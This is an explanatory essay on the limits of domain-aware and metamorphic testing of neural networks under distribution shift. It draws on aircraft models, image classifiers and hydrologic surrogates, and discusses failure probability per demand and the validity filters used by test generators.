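# Why domain-aware testing cannot guarantee a neural network's reliability on out-of-distribution production data

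## What reliability on new data means

Domain-aware testing checks a trained neural network using inputs or pass criteria that come from knowledge of the application. For example, suppose a network predicts the skin temperature of an aircraft wing. An engineer knows that warmer outside air should make the wing warmer, other things being equal. She can therefore raise the air temperature in the data from a recorded flight, run the network again and check that the predicted wing temperature rises. If it drops, she knows the prediction is wrong without needing data from a new flight. Developers ordinarily use a held-out test, in which they set aside part of their data before training and measure how often the network gets those examples right.

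Domain-aware tests find faults that a held-out test misses, but Ben Braiek (2022) wrote in *Debugging and Testing Deep Learning Software Systems* that such testing "still cannot guarantee 100% reliability of a DNN" (a deep neural network, meaning one with many layers). Much of this doctoral thesis from Polytechnique Montréal is about building such tests, some of them for aircraft models from Bombardier Aerospace. He thought the a guarantee was especially out of reach when the predicted quantity is highly nonlinear and when out-of-distribution (OOD) data can occur in production, that is, among the inputs a network receives once it is in use. A highly nonlinear quantity can bend sharply, so correct answers at two inputs are a poor guide to the answer in between. OOD inputs are, roughly, inputs unlike those the training data represent.

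"Reliability", "guarantee" and "out-of-distribution" each have several meanings in this literature. Depending on the meanings used, Ben Braiek's sentence is either almost trivially true or a substantial claim about what tests can establish.

### Fitting to an average

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training starts from $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its right answer $y_i$, and a loss $\ell$ that measures how far an answer is from the right one. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make the average loss small:

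$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(N_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation. The formula does not require the network to be right everywhere. Suppose 990 of 1,000 photographs of road signs were taken by day and 10 at night. A network that misreads every night photograph can still score 99%. Ben Braiek lists this neglect of minority cases as one hazard of fitting to an average. Another is the shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not in some setting that matters in practice.

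The held-out test is a poor check on either hazard because the held-out photographs come from the same collection. Again, about 1% of them show signs at night, and the network scores about 99%. That score is a good estimate of performance on photographs gathered in the same way. Treating it as a forecast of performance in use requires the i.i.d. assumption, that the training examples and all later inputs are independent draws from the same distribution.

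Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, argue that the i.i.d. assumption fails in most cases. Real inputs are practically endless, while a training set is finite and costs money to collect. Some cases are more likely than others to be collected (selection bias), and the retrieval method can favour certain groups (sampling bias). One of their examples is a set of traffic-sign images from an area where it rarely snows. They still treat success on i.i.d. data as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. This seems right, because a network that fails its held-out test will most likely also do badly on less familiar inputs, so the test is still useful as a filter.

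### The failure probability per demand

A held-out score leaves out any statement of how people will use the network. Software engineers have had a tool for this since the 1990s, the operational profile, which gives the probability with which each possible input occurs in use. (*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) traces the idea to a 1993 paper by Musa.) Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, combine the profile with the network's errors. Let $\mathbb{X}$ be the set of all possible inputs, $f(x)$ the true answer, $N(x)$ the network's answer and $O_p(x)$ the probability of input $x$ under the profile. The failure probability per demand is then

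$$\text{pfd}=\sum_{x\in\mathbb{X}}\mathbf{1}\{N(x)\neq f(x)\}\times O_p(x)$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 where the network is wrong and 0 where it is right, so the sum is the total weight the profile gives to inputs the network gets wrong. Safety engineers call each occasion on which a system has to act a "demand". *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines the pfd in the same way and interprets it as the share of inputs on which the network fails over an endless series of independently selected inputs.

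A sign-reading network that faces only three possible inputs is enough to show how much depends on the profile. The numbers are invented.

| Input | Network's answer | Profile A: mild city | Profile B: mountain winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sign by day | right | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Sign at night | right | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Sign under snow | wrong | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| **Failure probability per demand** | | **0.01** | **0.40** |

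The network has the same parameters in both columns, but it fails forty times as often in the second. Another network that handles snow but misreads signs at night might have a failure probability of 0.19 in the city and 0.10 in the mountains. The first network is more reliable in the city and less reliable in the mountains, so we can't say which network is better without specifying a profile.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, applied the operational profile to chatbots. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, recounts that in their evaluation OpenAI's older model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of a user's tasks resembled the first set and the rest resembled the second,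 the model would fail on about 13% of them. With the proportions reversed, it would fail on about 41%. Both mixes are hypothetical, and Zhao notes that the mixes in the original evaluation were also illustrations that nobody had measured.

The formula is also a simplification. Zhao states that it assumes the network always gives the same answer to the same input, its configuration stays fixed, and the test oracle, which is whatever decides whether an output is right or wrong, never errs. IEC 61508, the safety standard from which the measure comes, counts only dangerous failures. A network that predicts a quantity such as a temperature is almost never exactly right, so someone has to choose a tolerance before its outputs can be judged right or wrong.

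### How the data can shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the production data. The usual classification comes from splitting the joint probability of inputs $X$ and answers $Y$ in two ways, as in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025):

$$P(X,Y)=P(Y|X)\,P(X)=P(X|Y)\,P(Y)$$

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes while the relation between input and answer, $P(Y|X)$, stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. Their list of causes includes fog heavier than the designers anticipated, camera mountings that degrade and vibrate, and a software mistake in which one module works in Celsius and the rest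 of the system in Fahrenheit. The software mistake gives the network numbers it never received in training, even though the world has not changed.

Label shift is a change in how often each class occurs, $P(Y)$, while the members of each class look the same as before. It happens, for example, when a disease-screening network is moved from a general clinic to a specialist hospital, where a much larger share of patients are ill.

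Concept shift is a change in $P(Y|X)$. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a language model trained on data from before 2023, which may answer "Which team does Messi play for?" with Paris Saint-Germain. The correct answer has changed to Inter Miami, even though the question is worded exactly as before.

In the formula for the failure probability, a change in the inputs alone changes how $O_p$ weights them, but the network still gets the same inputs wrong. Concept shift changes $f$, so answers that used to be right become wrong, even if every input is familiar. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* describes concept shift as perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because $P(Y|X)$ is what a supervised network estimates.

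The risk that the relation between inputs and outputs will change depends on the kind of data. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), covariate shift prevails in computer vision because people label images consistently, whereas changed relations are common in tables of records because the tables omit relevant variables. For example, two workers with the same age, schooling and hours can earn different amounts in different regions if no column records local wages. The aircraft networks in Ben Braiek's thesis take rows of measurements, so a missing variable could cause the same problem for them.

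A shift need not involve any new input, either. The mountain winter in the table contains nothing that the mild city lacks. Only the proportions differ. A formula in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) measures such movement as half the sum of the absolute changes in each condition's share:

$$\Delta=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{s}\left|\omega_s^{\text{observed}}-\omega_s^{\text{release}}\right|$$

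Here $\omega_s$ is the share of use that falls under condition $s$, at release and later on. Between the city and the mountains, $\Delta$ is ½(0.30 + 0.09 + 0.39) = 0.39, which equals the rise in the failure probability. This is the worst case, because the failure probability cannot change by more than $\Delta$ as long as the network's accuracy within each condition stays fixed. To compute $\Delta$, an operator has to record which conditions occurred, and a monitor that uses only sensor statistics may not detect the change.

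### Two senses of "out-of-distribution"

Researchers use "OOD" (out-of-distribution) for an input unlike the training data, but some also use it for an input on which the network errs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) separate the two in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* and call the second "out of model scope". A network's scope is the set of inputs it answers correctly, so scope is specific to each network and changes with retraining. Whether an input resembles the training data does not depend on which network is trained on that data.

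A network can classify an input correctly even when it is unlike the training data. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their network classified 93.7% of the original images correctly, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3, and 37.9% at 4. No brightness factor marks the point where the images become out-of-distribution, and whichever threshold one chooses, the network still classifies some of the images beyond it correctly.

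The reverse failure, in which a network misclassifies an in-distribution input, is more dangerous. The same network misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on, and those images are certainly in-distribution because they are the training data.

Being OOD does imply an error in one case, when the right answer is not among those the network can give. A network that only sorts cats from dogs, for example, must be wrong about an aeroplane. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most researchers in the field mean this kind of input when they say OOD. The network's confidence will not necessarily reveal the error, because such a network can label the aeroplane confidently if its image happens to have the features that separate cats from dogs, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*.

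Guérin and colleagues tested how far the two senses differ in practice by simulating a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every OOD image and accepts all others. They ran it with 27 OOD datasets and two network designs. The detector did best when the OOD images came from new classes, but even then it typically let through more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network made those errors on in-distribution images. It missed a larger share when the OOD images were altered images.

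Engineers who certify systems also consider the operational design domain, the stated set of conditions under which a system is meant to operate. Hodge and colleagues illustrate it with a sign detector for European cars. Chinese signs are outside the detector's domain, but even within that domain, the network may not have learned a rare European sign from a handful of training images, or may have failed to learn some other sign because the developers tuned training for the best overall score. The network can therefore be unreliable even when the car stays within its declared conditions.

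Some authors define OOD by the model's error. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls the term a misnomer for many applications and ties it to the model's performance. Ben Braiek, who builds a detector for aircraft design models, similarly counts a data point as OOD if the network's error on it exceeds a margin he estimates from validation data. This definition is practical, but applying it requires the correct output, which is usually not yet known in production.

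### What a guarantee could promise

Bensalem and colleagues distinguish guarantees by strength. A deterministic guarantee rules out failure altogether. A probabilistic guarantee rules it out with a stated probability: the network will be right on the next input with probability 99%, say. A statistical guarantee is weaker again, because it rests on a sample and allows for the chance that the sample was a lucky one. It has the form

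$$P\big(\text{err}_{\mathcal{D}}\le\varepsilon\big)>1-\delta$$

where $\text{err}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the network's failure probability on inputs from the operational distribution $\mathcal{D}$. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.01 and $\delta$ = 0.05, an engineer may state with more than 95% confidence that the network fails on at most one input in a hundred.

Bensalem and colleagues consider deterministic guarantees infeasible for a whole system in an open environment, because nobody can list in advance what the environment will contain. They know of no practical method for tight probabilistic guarantees either, which leaves statistical ones. They also examine distribution-aware testing, which is closely related to domain-aware testing and uses a model of the training data to keep test inputs realistic. They say it finds more meaningful faults but cannot give a deterministic guarantee of safety.

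Taken literally, Ben Braiek's "100% reliability" is a deterministic guarantee, and few would dispute that a finite set of tests cannot provide one. He presented the sentence as his reason for building the detector, which passes suspicious inputs to a slower and more exact simulation, not as a result. His remark about OOD data is nearly circular if OOD means "the network errs badly here", because a network that meets such inputs in production is by definition not fully reliable.

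If OOD simply means "unlike the training data", the remark is more informative and also applies to the weaker guarantees. Suppose an engineer tests the sign reader on a large random sample from the mild city and establishes, with high confidence, that its failure probability is at most 2%. This bound holds for $\mathcal{D}$ = profile A. Once the car drives into the mountains, the true failure probability is 40%, even though the testing and statistics were correct.

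## Testing a network against rules from physics and the application

In a held-out test, the answer recorded with each example serves as the test oracle. An engineer who invents a new input, such as a flight nobody has flown, has no recorded answer to compare with the network's. She could get one by flying the aircraft or running a detailed simulation, but developers often train a network because flights and simulations are so expensive. Hydrologists can be in a worse position because, as Reichert, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models*, nobody can check predictions for conditions beyond past patterns against observed data.

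Metamorphic testing, a software-testing technique from the 1990s, avoids the problem by running a program twice and comparing the two outputs, so the tester doesn't need the true answer for either input. For example, a tester may not know the sine of 1.234, but sin(x) always equals sin(π − x), so a program that computes sines should give the same result for 1.234 and π − 1.234. If the results differ, at least one of them is wrong. The rule that links the two outputs is called a metamorphic relation.

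However, comparing the two outputs does not show which one is wrong, and it misses any error that leaves them still satisfying the rule. For example, a program that returns 0 for every number passes the sine test.

Ben Braiek, Reid and Khomh (2022) test neural networks with two kinds of relation in *Physics-Guided Adversarial Machine Learning for Aircraft Systems Simulation*. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the output, such as shifting a sensor reading by less than its noise. A directional test changes the input in a way that should raise or lower the output. Ben Braiek and colleagues call these relations sensitivity rules and take the expected directions from physics.

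### From a physical law to a search

Ben Braiek and colleagues tested two kinds of model on flight data from Bombardier. One predicts an aircraft's angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, from airspeed, weight and the positions of the slats and flaps. Its data came from 1,338 steady flights. The other predicts the temperature at two sensors on the front edge of a wing, where hot air from inside prevents ice. Its data came from only 90 flights, because a pilot may have to hold conditions steady for tens of minutes to produce one usable data point. Ten-fold cross-validation therefore tested the wing model on about nine held-out flights at a time.

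First, an engineer writes down the rules. A wing holds an aircraft up by pushing air downwards. At higher speed it needs to deflect the air less to produce the same force, so the angle of attack should fall as speed rises. The angle should rise with weight, because a heavier aircraft needs more force. For the heated wing, warmer outside air, warmer supply air and higher supply pressure should all raise the skin temperature, while flying faster should lower it. The engineers left slats and flaps out of the wing rules because their effect depends on the sensor's exact position, and calculating it would require a detailed simulation of the local airflow.

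Each rule then marks out a region around each recorded flight. Suppose a rule states that raising $x_1$ and lowering $x_2$ must raise the output. The test inputs $\hat{x}$ for that flight are those with

$$x_1<\hat{x}_1<M_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad m_2<\hat{x}_2<x_2$$

where $M_1$ is the highest foreseeable value of the first input and $m_2$ the lowest foreseeable value of the second. Inputs that the rule does not mention stay where they were, give or take the sensor noise. Some points in this box could never occur, since the top speed of an aircraft depends on its altitude, for example. The testers therefore also required each input to fit the flight envelope, the combinations of speed, altitude and air temperature in which the aircraft operates. An input that meets these conditions counts as valid.

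Next comes a measure of how badly the network breaks the rule. If the output should rise, the measure is

$$\text{dev}=N(x)-N(\hat{x})$$

and the network violates the rule when dev exceeds a tolerance that the engineers choose. For a rule under which the output should fall, the two terms swap places, and for an invariance test the measure is the absolute difference. To take invented numbers, say the network predicts a skin temperature of 40 °C for a recorded flight and 37 °C for the same flight in warmer air. The deviation is 3 °C, which is a violation if the tolerance is 1 °C.

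The box contains infinitely many points, so a search algorithm has to choose which to try. Ben Braiek and colleagues compared two, with random sampling as a baseline. In particle swarm optimisation, a population of candidate inputs moves through the box, and each candidate moves towards the worst violation on its own path so far and the worst found by the whole population. A genetic algorithm instead keeps the candidates with the largest deviations, combines pairs of them and adds random changes. Both methods normally look for a single best solution, but here the program stored every violation it found, because the aim was to collect many different ones.

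The last step is repair. The developers fine-tune the network, that is, train it further, with a penalty for the violations added to the usual loss. For a rule under which the output should rise, the penalty is

$$R=\big(\max(\text{tol},\,N(x)-N(\hat{x}))-\text{tol}\big)^2$$

In the invented example the penalty is (3 − 1)² = 4, and it drops to zero once the second prediction is no more than 1 °C below the first. The penalty doesn't specify a correct temperature for the altered input, because nobody knows it. Training can reduce the penalty by raising the prediction for the altered flight or by lowering the prediction for the real one, and only the ordinary loss on the recorded data discourages the second option. Fine-tuning starts from a network with a low error on the data and a high penalty, so without adjustment the optimiser would sacrifice accuracy to reduce the penalty. To prevent this,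 the team rescaled the penalty during training to keep it similar in size to the ordinary loss.

### What the aircraft studies found

All three methods found violations in both models. The table gives the average number of distinct violations near training flights from about 903,000 generated inputs, followed by the effects of fine-tuning. Where a cell has two figures for repairs, the first is for angle of attack and the second is for wing temperature.

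| Search | Violations: angle of attack | Violations: wing temperature | Violations repaired | Change in error: angle of attack | Change in error: two wing sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 3,186 | 67 | 81%, 100% | −0.2% | +15.7%, +5.3% |
| Genetic | 2,161 | 56 | 78%, 99% | −10.8% | −2.7%, −4.8% |
| Swarm | 25,134 | 3,885 | 85%, 99.9% | +100% | +8.2%, −9.3% |

Summarising this work in his thesis, Ben Braiek reports that fine-tuning repaired 88.5% of the violations on average and reduced the error on the original test data by an average of 6%. Both figures are for the genetic search alone. The 6% is the mean of only three changes, one for each predicted quantity, so it is weak evidence that repairing physics violations generally makes a network more accurate.

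The swarm search found by far the most violations, but training on them doubled the average error in the angle of attack, from about 0.5° to 1.0°. The Bombardier engineers thought that a model with an error of 1° that followed the physics throughout the flight envelope could be more useful for some purposes than an inconsistent one with an error of 0.5°. Although that preference is reasonable for people who use the model to predict what would happen if an input changed, the training made the network less accurate on the only inputs with known correct answers.

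To measure the repair, Ben Braiek and colleagues describe rechecking the violations they had already found near held-out flights to see whether they persisted. This fairly tests whether the repair carries over to flights outside the training set. However, a new search aimed at the repaired network might find violations that the first search did not reach, and the repair figures would not include them.

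The violation counts also don't measure how often a network fails in use. For the same wing model, violations made up about 0.4% of the inputs from the swarm search and less than 0.01% of the random ones. The swarm search looks for inputs on which the network does badly, so its rate mainly reflects how good the search is. To estimate the probability of failure per demand, testers would have to draw inputs according to the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use.

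### Realistic changes to images, sound and text

Physics does not predict a direction of change for a label such as "cat", so the natural rule for classifiers is invariance. A slightly darker photograph of a cat should still be labeled "cat". Ben Braiek and Khomh (2019) built the tool *DeepEvolution* on this idea, first for image networks. The version in Ben Braiek's thesis also covers audio and text.

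The tool takes inputs that the network classifies correctly and applies combinations of changes to them. For images, these include changing the brightness, blurring, rotating and masking small areas. For sound, they include shifting the pitch and adding background noises such as rain or footsteps, and for text, adding typing errors and substituting synonyms. Several mild changes can together make an input unrecognisable, so the tool discards images that score below 0.8 on a standard measure of similarity to the original. It also discards sounds whose signal is less than 20 decibels above the noise, and texts with more than a quarter of their content edited. Two of the researchers also checked a sample by eye and ear.

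To find a bad image, DeepEvolution searches over the settings of the changes made to the original, such as the angle of rotation and the amount of blur. There are far fewer of these settings than the many thousands of pixel values that a direct search would have to adjust. DeepEvolution favours settings that shift the network's class probabilities far from those for the original input while keeping the altered input similar to it. Ben Braiek tried eight search algorithms on two networks for each type of data, generating 460,800 inputs per run.

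DeepEvolution found misclassified inputs at rates of 41% for images, 24.5% for audio and 5% for text. Each rate matches the average of the best search results for two networks, which differed widely for images. The best search reached 72% on EfficientNet, a compact image network, and 10% on a vision transformer, a larger design whose training had already included many such distortions. Random changes produced rates of 24% and 2.5% on the same two networks. Ben Braiek suggests that the text rates were low because a misspelled word often turns into one that the network ignores.

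As with the aircraft, the percentages are shares of the generated inputs, and a user whose photographs are mostly sharp and well lit would see far fewer errors. The tests do show that a network with a good held-out score can fail under ordinary kinds of disturbance, and they give the developer the failing examples. DeepEvolution can also compare a network with a compressed copy meant for a phone or other small device, using the original network as the oracle. The best searches found disagreements on about 21.5% of generated images, 24% of sounds and 2% of texts. Each disagreement is a side effect of compression, whichever network is right.

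### A wrong network that obeys the rule

A network can satisfy a correct rule everywhere and still be badly wrong. In an invented example, the rule is that an aircraft's climb time must increase with its weight. The true time is 10 minutes at 20 tonnes and rises by 0.5 minutes per tonne up to 30 tonnes. Beyond that, the engines are near their limit and each tonne adds 4 minutes. The aircraft in all the recorded flights weighed 30 tonnes or less, and the network has learned the slope of 0.5 minutes per tonne and applies it to heavier aircraft too.

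| Weight (tonnes) | True climb time (minutes) | Network's prediction (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 15 | 15 |
| 32 | 23 | 16 |
| 35 | 35 | 17.5 |

A tester takes a recorded flight at 28 tonnes and searches all weights from there to 36 tonnes, the heaviest foreseeable weight. At 35 tonnes, the network predicts half the true time. But its prediction rises with every added kilogram, as the rule requires, so no search can find a violation. The held-out score is also perfect, and the fine-tuning penalty is zero, so the repair step has nothing to correct.

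She could try a stricter rule, that each extra tonne must add at least as much time as the one before. The network passes again, because on a straight line every tonne adds the same amount. A rule that each tonne above 30 must add at least 3 minutes would expose the fault, but she could only write it if she already knew about the bend. A rule is limited by what its writer knows, and engineers tend to be much more confident about the direction of an effect than about its size.

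Reichert and colleagues found a similar problem in real models when they applied metamorphic tests to hydrologic models, some learned from data and others built around simplified descriptions of water storage and flow. The learned models were more accurate in calibration and validation, but the size and sometimes even the sign of their responses to changed conditions depended on the training data. Models that passed the tests could still give different quantitative predictions for the same river, and at most one of those predictions can be right.

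Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, inserted ten faults, one at a time, into a network that predicts, on a mesh of points, how a fluid flows past a cylinder. They tested for each fault with three rules: renumbering the points must not change the predicted flow, mirroring the flow must mirror the prediction, and the prediction must conserve mass about as well as the reference data do. The rules caught five of the ten faults, and the researchers note that those five were gross corruptions.

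One of the missed faults resembles the climb-time error. Li and colleagues multiplied every output by a constant, trying values from 1.1 to 4 on six trained versions of the network, and no rule caught it. A prediction four times too large is still symmetric, and its conservation measure stayed below the alarm threshold. Another fault set the sideways velocity to zero. When it affected up to 99% of the points, the numbering rule caught it in all six versions, because the result then depended on which points had which numbers. When it affected every point, all the rules missed it, because a field of zeros is the same however one numbers or reflects it.

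Adding more rules helps if they catch errors that the existing rules miss, but many wrong networks will normally still satisfy every rule until the rules determine the correct output values. A set of rules that does this amounts to the simulation the engineer wanted to avoid writing.

### Rules on inputs outside the training data

Defenders of metamorphic testing can fairly reply that it can check a network on out-of-distribution inputs without labels, whereas a held-out test needs labels that nobody has. A failure is strong evidence that the network is unreliable on these inputs, even if a pass is only weak evidence of reliability, and recent work shows that networks do fail on them.

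*HydroTuring* (2026) is a set of physics tests for models that turn weather records into river flow. One case study applies it to a flood-forecasting LSTM, a type of network that processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward. Eleven of the tests apply to this model, which outputs only streamflow. It passed those whose expected results follow from its structure or from a plausible response to climate. For example, adding a storm later in the record does not change its predictions for earlier days, and it predicts more runoff from a wetter catchment. It failed every test that moved the input outside its training conditions.

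In one of those failures, adding 120 mm of rain lowered the model's predicted runoff by 0.18 mm per day. In another, replacing daily weather records with hourly ones for the same month changed the total predicted runoff by an amount equal to 73.8% of the rainfall, when the test allowed at most 10%. An engineer can tell that something is wrong in both cases without any river measurements.

Testing against rules can also reveal faults that accuracy tests miss on more familiar data. The fluid network of Li and colleagues had a median error of about 2% when predicting one step ahead on a test flow. The team then built a perfectly symmetric mesh, on which a mirrored input must give a mirrored output, and the network failed this test in all 18 trials. A network can therefore have a low median error and still miss a basic symmetry of the problem. The trials do not show how large the errors would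 be in normal use, because the mesh was artificial and had no cylinder.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) compared metamorphic tests with tests that use labelled answers. The labelled tests found more faults overall, but the metamorphic tests needed no labels and found faults that the labelled tests had missed. These results support using both where labels are available, rather than replacing labels with rules.

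### When the rule or the tolerance is wrong

A failure is strong evidence only if the rule holds for the input in question. Physical laws are reliable, but the simplified versions that engineers write into a test suite hold only under certain conditions. The rule linking weight and angle of attack, for example, assumes small angles and a thin, smooth wing. The Bombardier engineers warned Ben Braiek and colleagues that in more complicated systems, large changes to several inputs at once can have combined effects that the simple rules do not cover. Such changes also take a test furthest from the recorded data.

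Li and colleagues found that several obvious-sounding rules do not apply. In their standard test mesh for flow past a cylinder, the cylinder is 7.2 mm off-centre, so even a perfect simulator would fail an exact mirror-symmetry test. A common form of mass conservation assumes constant fluid density, but in their second case, fast air flowing over an aerofoil, the density varied by a factor of about 2.25, so a network that obeyed the rule would have been wrong. They also had language models propose 25 candidate rules, of which a panel of other language models kept only four unchanged.

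They address this by screening each rule before using it. The rule must have a physical or software basis, the altered input must satisfy the rule's conditions, and the boundaries and outputs must correspond after the change. The tolerance must also exceed the error in measuring the violation. On the coarse cylinder mesh, even the reference data clearly violated mass conservation by their measure, so they postponed judging absolute conservation. This screening takes expert time, which offsets some of the saving from not needing labels.

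False alarms are common when the check is imprecise. In the language-model study, people examined 967 violations by hand and judged that on average 62% were real faults. Some false alarms can arise because a task has more than one right answer. For example, David Bowie is both the singer and the author of "Space Oddity", so a program that expects the same relation each time may report an error when the model switches from one to the other.

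A test's tolerance can be too tight or too loose. An early version of the aircraft method had no tolerance and reported large numbers of violations, most of them tiny deviations in noisy data. Fine-tuning then pushed the network to follow the theory more closely than the sensor data did. A tolerance that is too loose hides real faults. The choice of threshold can also decide the result. The flood model in *HydroTuring* failed a warming test because its runoff fell by 0.088 for each unit of added evaporative demand, and the test required a fall of at least 0.10. The same model would have passed if the minimum had been 0.08.

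In the same warming test, part of the model's weak response came from an input that described two different climates. The model receives fixed descriptions of each catchment's climate along with the weather record, and the testers had warmed only the weather record. When they also updated the descriptions, the response became stronger.

A mistaken rule does the most damage when it is used to repair the network. An engineer can dismiss a violation in a test report. During fine-tuning, however, the penalty for violating the rule pushes correct predictions towards wrong ones, and there are no labels at those inputs to correct the error.

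### A search that comes back empty

Even when the rules are right, a search can miss violations. In the wing model, near the held-out flights, the genetic search found an average of 1.2 violations in about 40,000 generated inputs, and random sampling found 3.3. The swarm search found 113 with the same network, rules and number of inputs. A team that had used only the genetic search could easily have decided that the network was nearly free of violations.

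If the swarm search found nothing, that would be better evidence, but only relative to the searches people have tried. Nagisetty (2021), in *Domain Knowledge Guided Testing and Training of Neural Networks*, wrote the domain knowledge as logical constraints and used the network's gradients to look for inputs that meet them. Gradients indicate which small change to an input will alter the output fastest, which is information the swarm and genetic methods don't use. A method like this might therefore find inputs that they miss, but it could also miss inputs that a later method would find.

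The tests also search a limited region, because each one starts at a recorded flight and moves only in directions that a rule allows. When the wing's anti-icing system is on, the rules involve six inputs. Each can go up or down, which gives 64 combinations. The two directional rules cover only the combination in which every change should warm the wing and the one in which every change should cool it. If an aircraft flies both higher and faster than in the recorded flight, the added altitude should warm the wing and the added speed should cool it, but the rules do not specify which effect is larger. The tester may be able to reach that condition from another recorded flight, but with only 90 flights, some conditions are probably unreachable from any of them.

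It makes sense to start from real data because an altered flight is much more likely to be valid than an invented one. But this approach produces the fewest tests where there is the least data. Developers can cover a wider range of conditions by generating realistic inputs with a model of the data, though they still need a way to judge the network's outputs.

Nagisetty, whose tool is itself a testing method, writes that such methods "do not provide any certificates of guarantee". A formal proof can guarantee that a network obeys a stated rule throughout a stated region, but it takes much more computation. Even a proof would not have helped with the climb times, because the network's prediction does increase with weight at every point from 20 to 36 tonnes. The proof would succeed, and the network would still predict 17.5 minutes at 35 tonnes.

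## Generating realistic test inputs and measuring their coverage

The aircraft tests never moved far from a recorded flight. Developers can use a second network, trained on realistic data, to produce inputs that resemble no single recorded example. Some of these inputs may be nonsense, and an ordinary classifier won't reject them, because it gives an answer for any input of the right size, as the cat-and-dog network does for an aeroplane. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, contrast this with a program that computes square roots, which can report an error when it receives a negative number. A poor generator can therefore produce many "failures" on images that nobody could label, which developers then have to sort by hand.

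A useful test input is valid, meaning it could occur in the application and has a correct answer. A program can't check either condition directly, so researchers have instead measured how closely inputs resemble the training data.

### Filtering with a model of the training data

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, scored test images with a variational autoencoder trained on the same images as the network under test. The autoencoder's encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and its decoder reconstructs the image from that list. The decoder gives a mean and a spread for each pixel, and the score is how probable the original image is under those values. The autoencoder reconstructs images like its training data well and others badly, so a low score suggests an input unlike the training data.

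An image counts as invalid if its score falls below a threshold. To set the threshold, the team used a second collection of images that were the same size but showed different things. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they used pictures of clothes and chose the threshold that best separated the two sets. The resulting filter misclassified fewer than 2% of the images in either set.

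They then ran the filter on tests from three older generators, DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic. These tools alter existing images to provoke errors and to activate as many of the network's neurons as possible. Across eight networks that read handwritten digits or house numbers, the filter classified 42% of the tests as invalid on average, and it rejected every test from DeepConcolic. It rejected more than 90% of the tests that covered part of a handwritten digit with a patch of random pixels, but fewer than 1% of those that altered small squares of the image.

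The same score can also steer the generator. DeepXplore already has an objective, $g(x)$, that grows when an image $x$ activates new neurons or makes networks disagree. Dola and colleagues added the autoencoder's score $p(x)$ with a weight $\lambda$:

$$J(x)=g(x)+\lambda\,p(x)$$

The program repeatedly changes the image slightly in the direction that raises $J$. It keeps the result if the network makes an error and the score is above the threshold. For handwritten digits, this produced 5.6 times as many valid tests as running DeepXplore and filtering afterwards. Over all the networks, the average time to find a valid test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. But the autoencoder that steered the search also decided which tests were valid, so these figures count images that the autoencoder accepted, whether or not a person would.

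Berend and colleagues studied the same problem on a larger scale in *Cats Are Not Fish* (2020), with 451 experimental configurations and 42 networks. They found that retraining a network worked better when they considered the data distribution in choosing which test failures to retrain it on.

### Where people and filters disagree

Riccio and Tonella compared human judgements of generated images with those of two filters: the one by Dola and colleagues, and SelfOracle, another autoencoder, which sets its threshold from the training data alone. They counted an image as valid if a person could confidently give it a label from the task, even if it looked unrealistic. They ran five generators on handwritten digits, house numbers and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They recruited 220 people through a crowdsourcing site, had two of them judge each image, and dropped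 any image on which the two disagreed. The filters matched the human judgement 78% of the time on average.

These filters did far worse on some generators. Among DeepXplore's altered handwritten digits, people accepted 75 images and rejected 18. The filter of Dola and colleagues rejected 65 of the 75 good images and accepted all 18 bad ones. No other threshold would have separated the two groups, because any threshold low enough to accept the 65 would still have accepted the 18. The filter had separated digits from clothes almost perfectly, but it could not separate good distorted digits from bad ones. Riccio and Tonella attribute many of the wrong rejections to the background, which is black in MNIST and which DeepXplore had often made slightly grey.

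DeepJanus converts digits to outlines and redraws them, so it turned colour photographs of house numbers into black-and-white shapes. People agreed on 76 images and recognised a house number in 46 of them, but both filters rejected all 46.

On ImageNet the filters had the opposite fault and accepted everything, including some images from the generator Sinvad that people said showed no real object. Riccio and Tonella suggest that an autoencoder trained on such varied photographs can reconstruct almost any image from small patches of texture and edge, whether or not the patches form a recognizable object.

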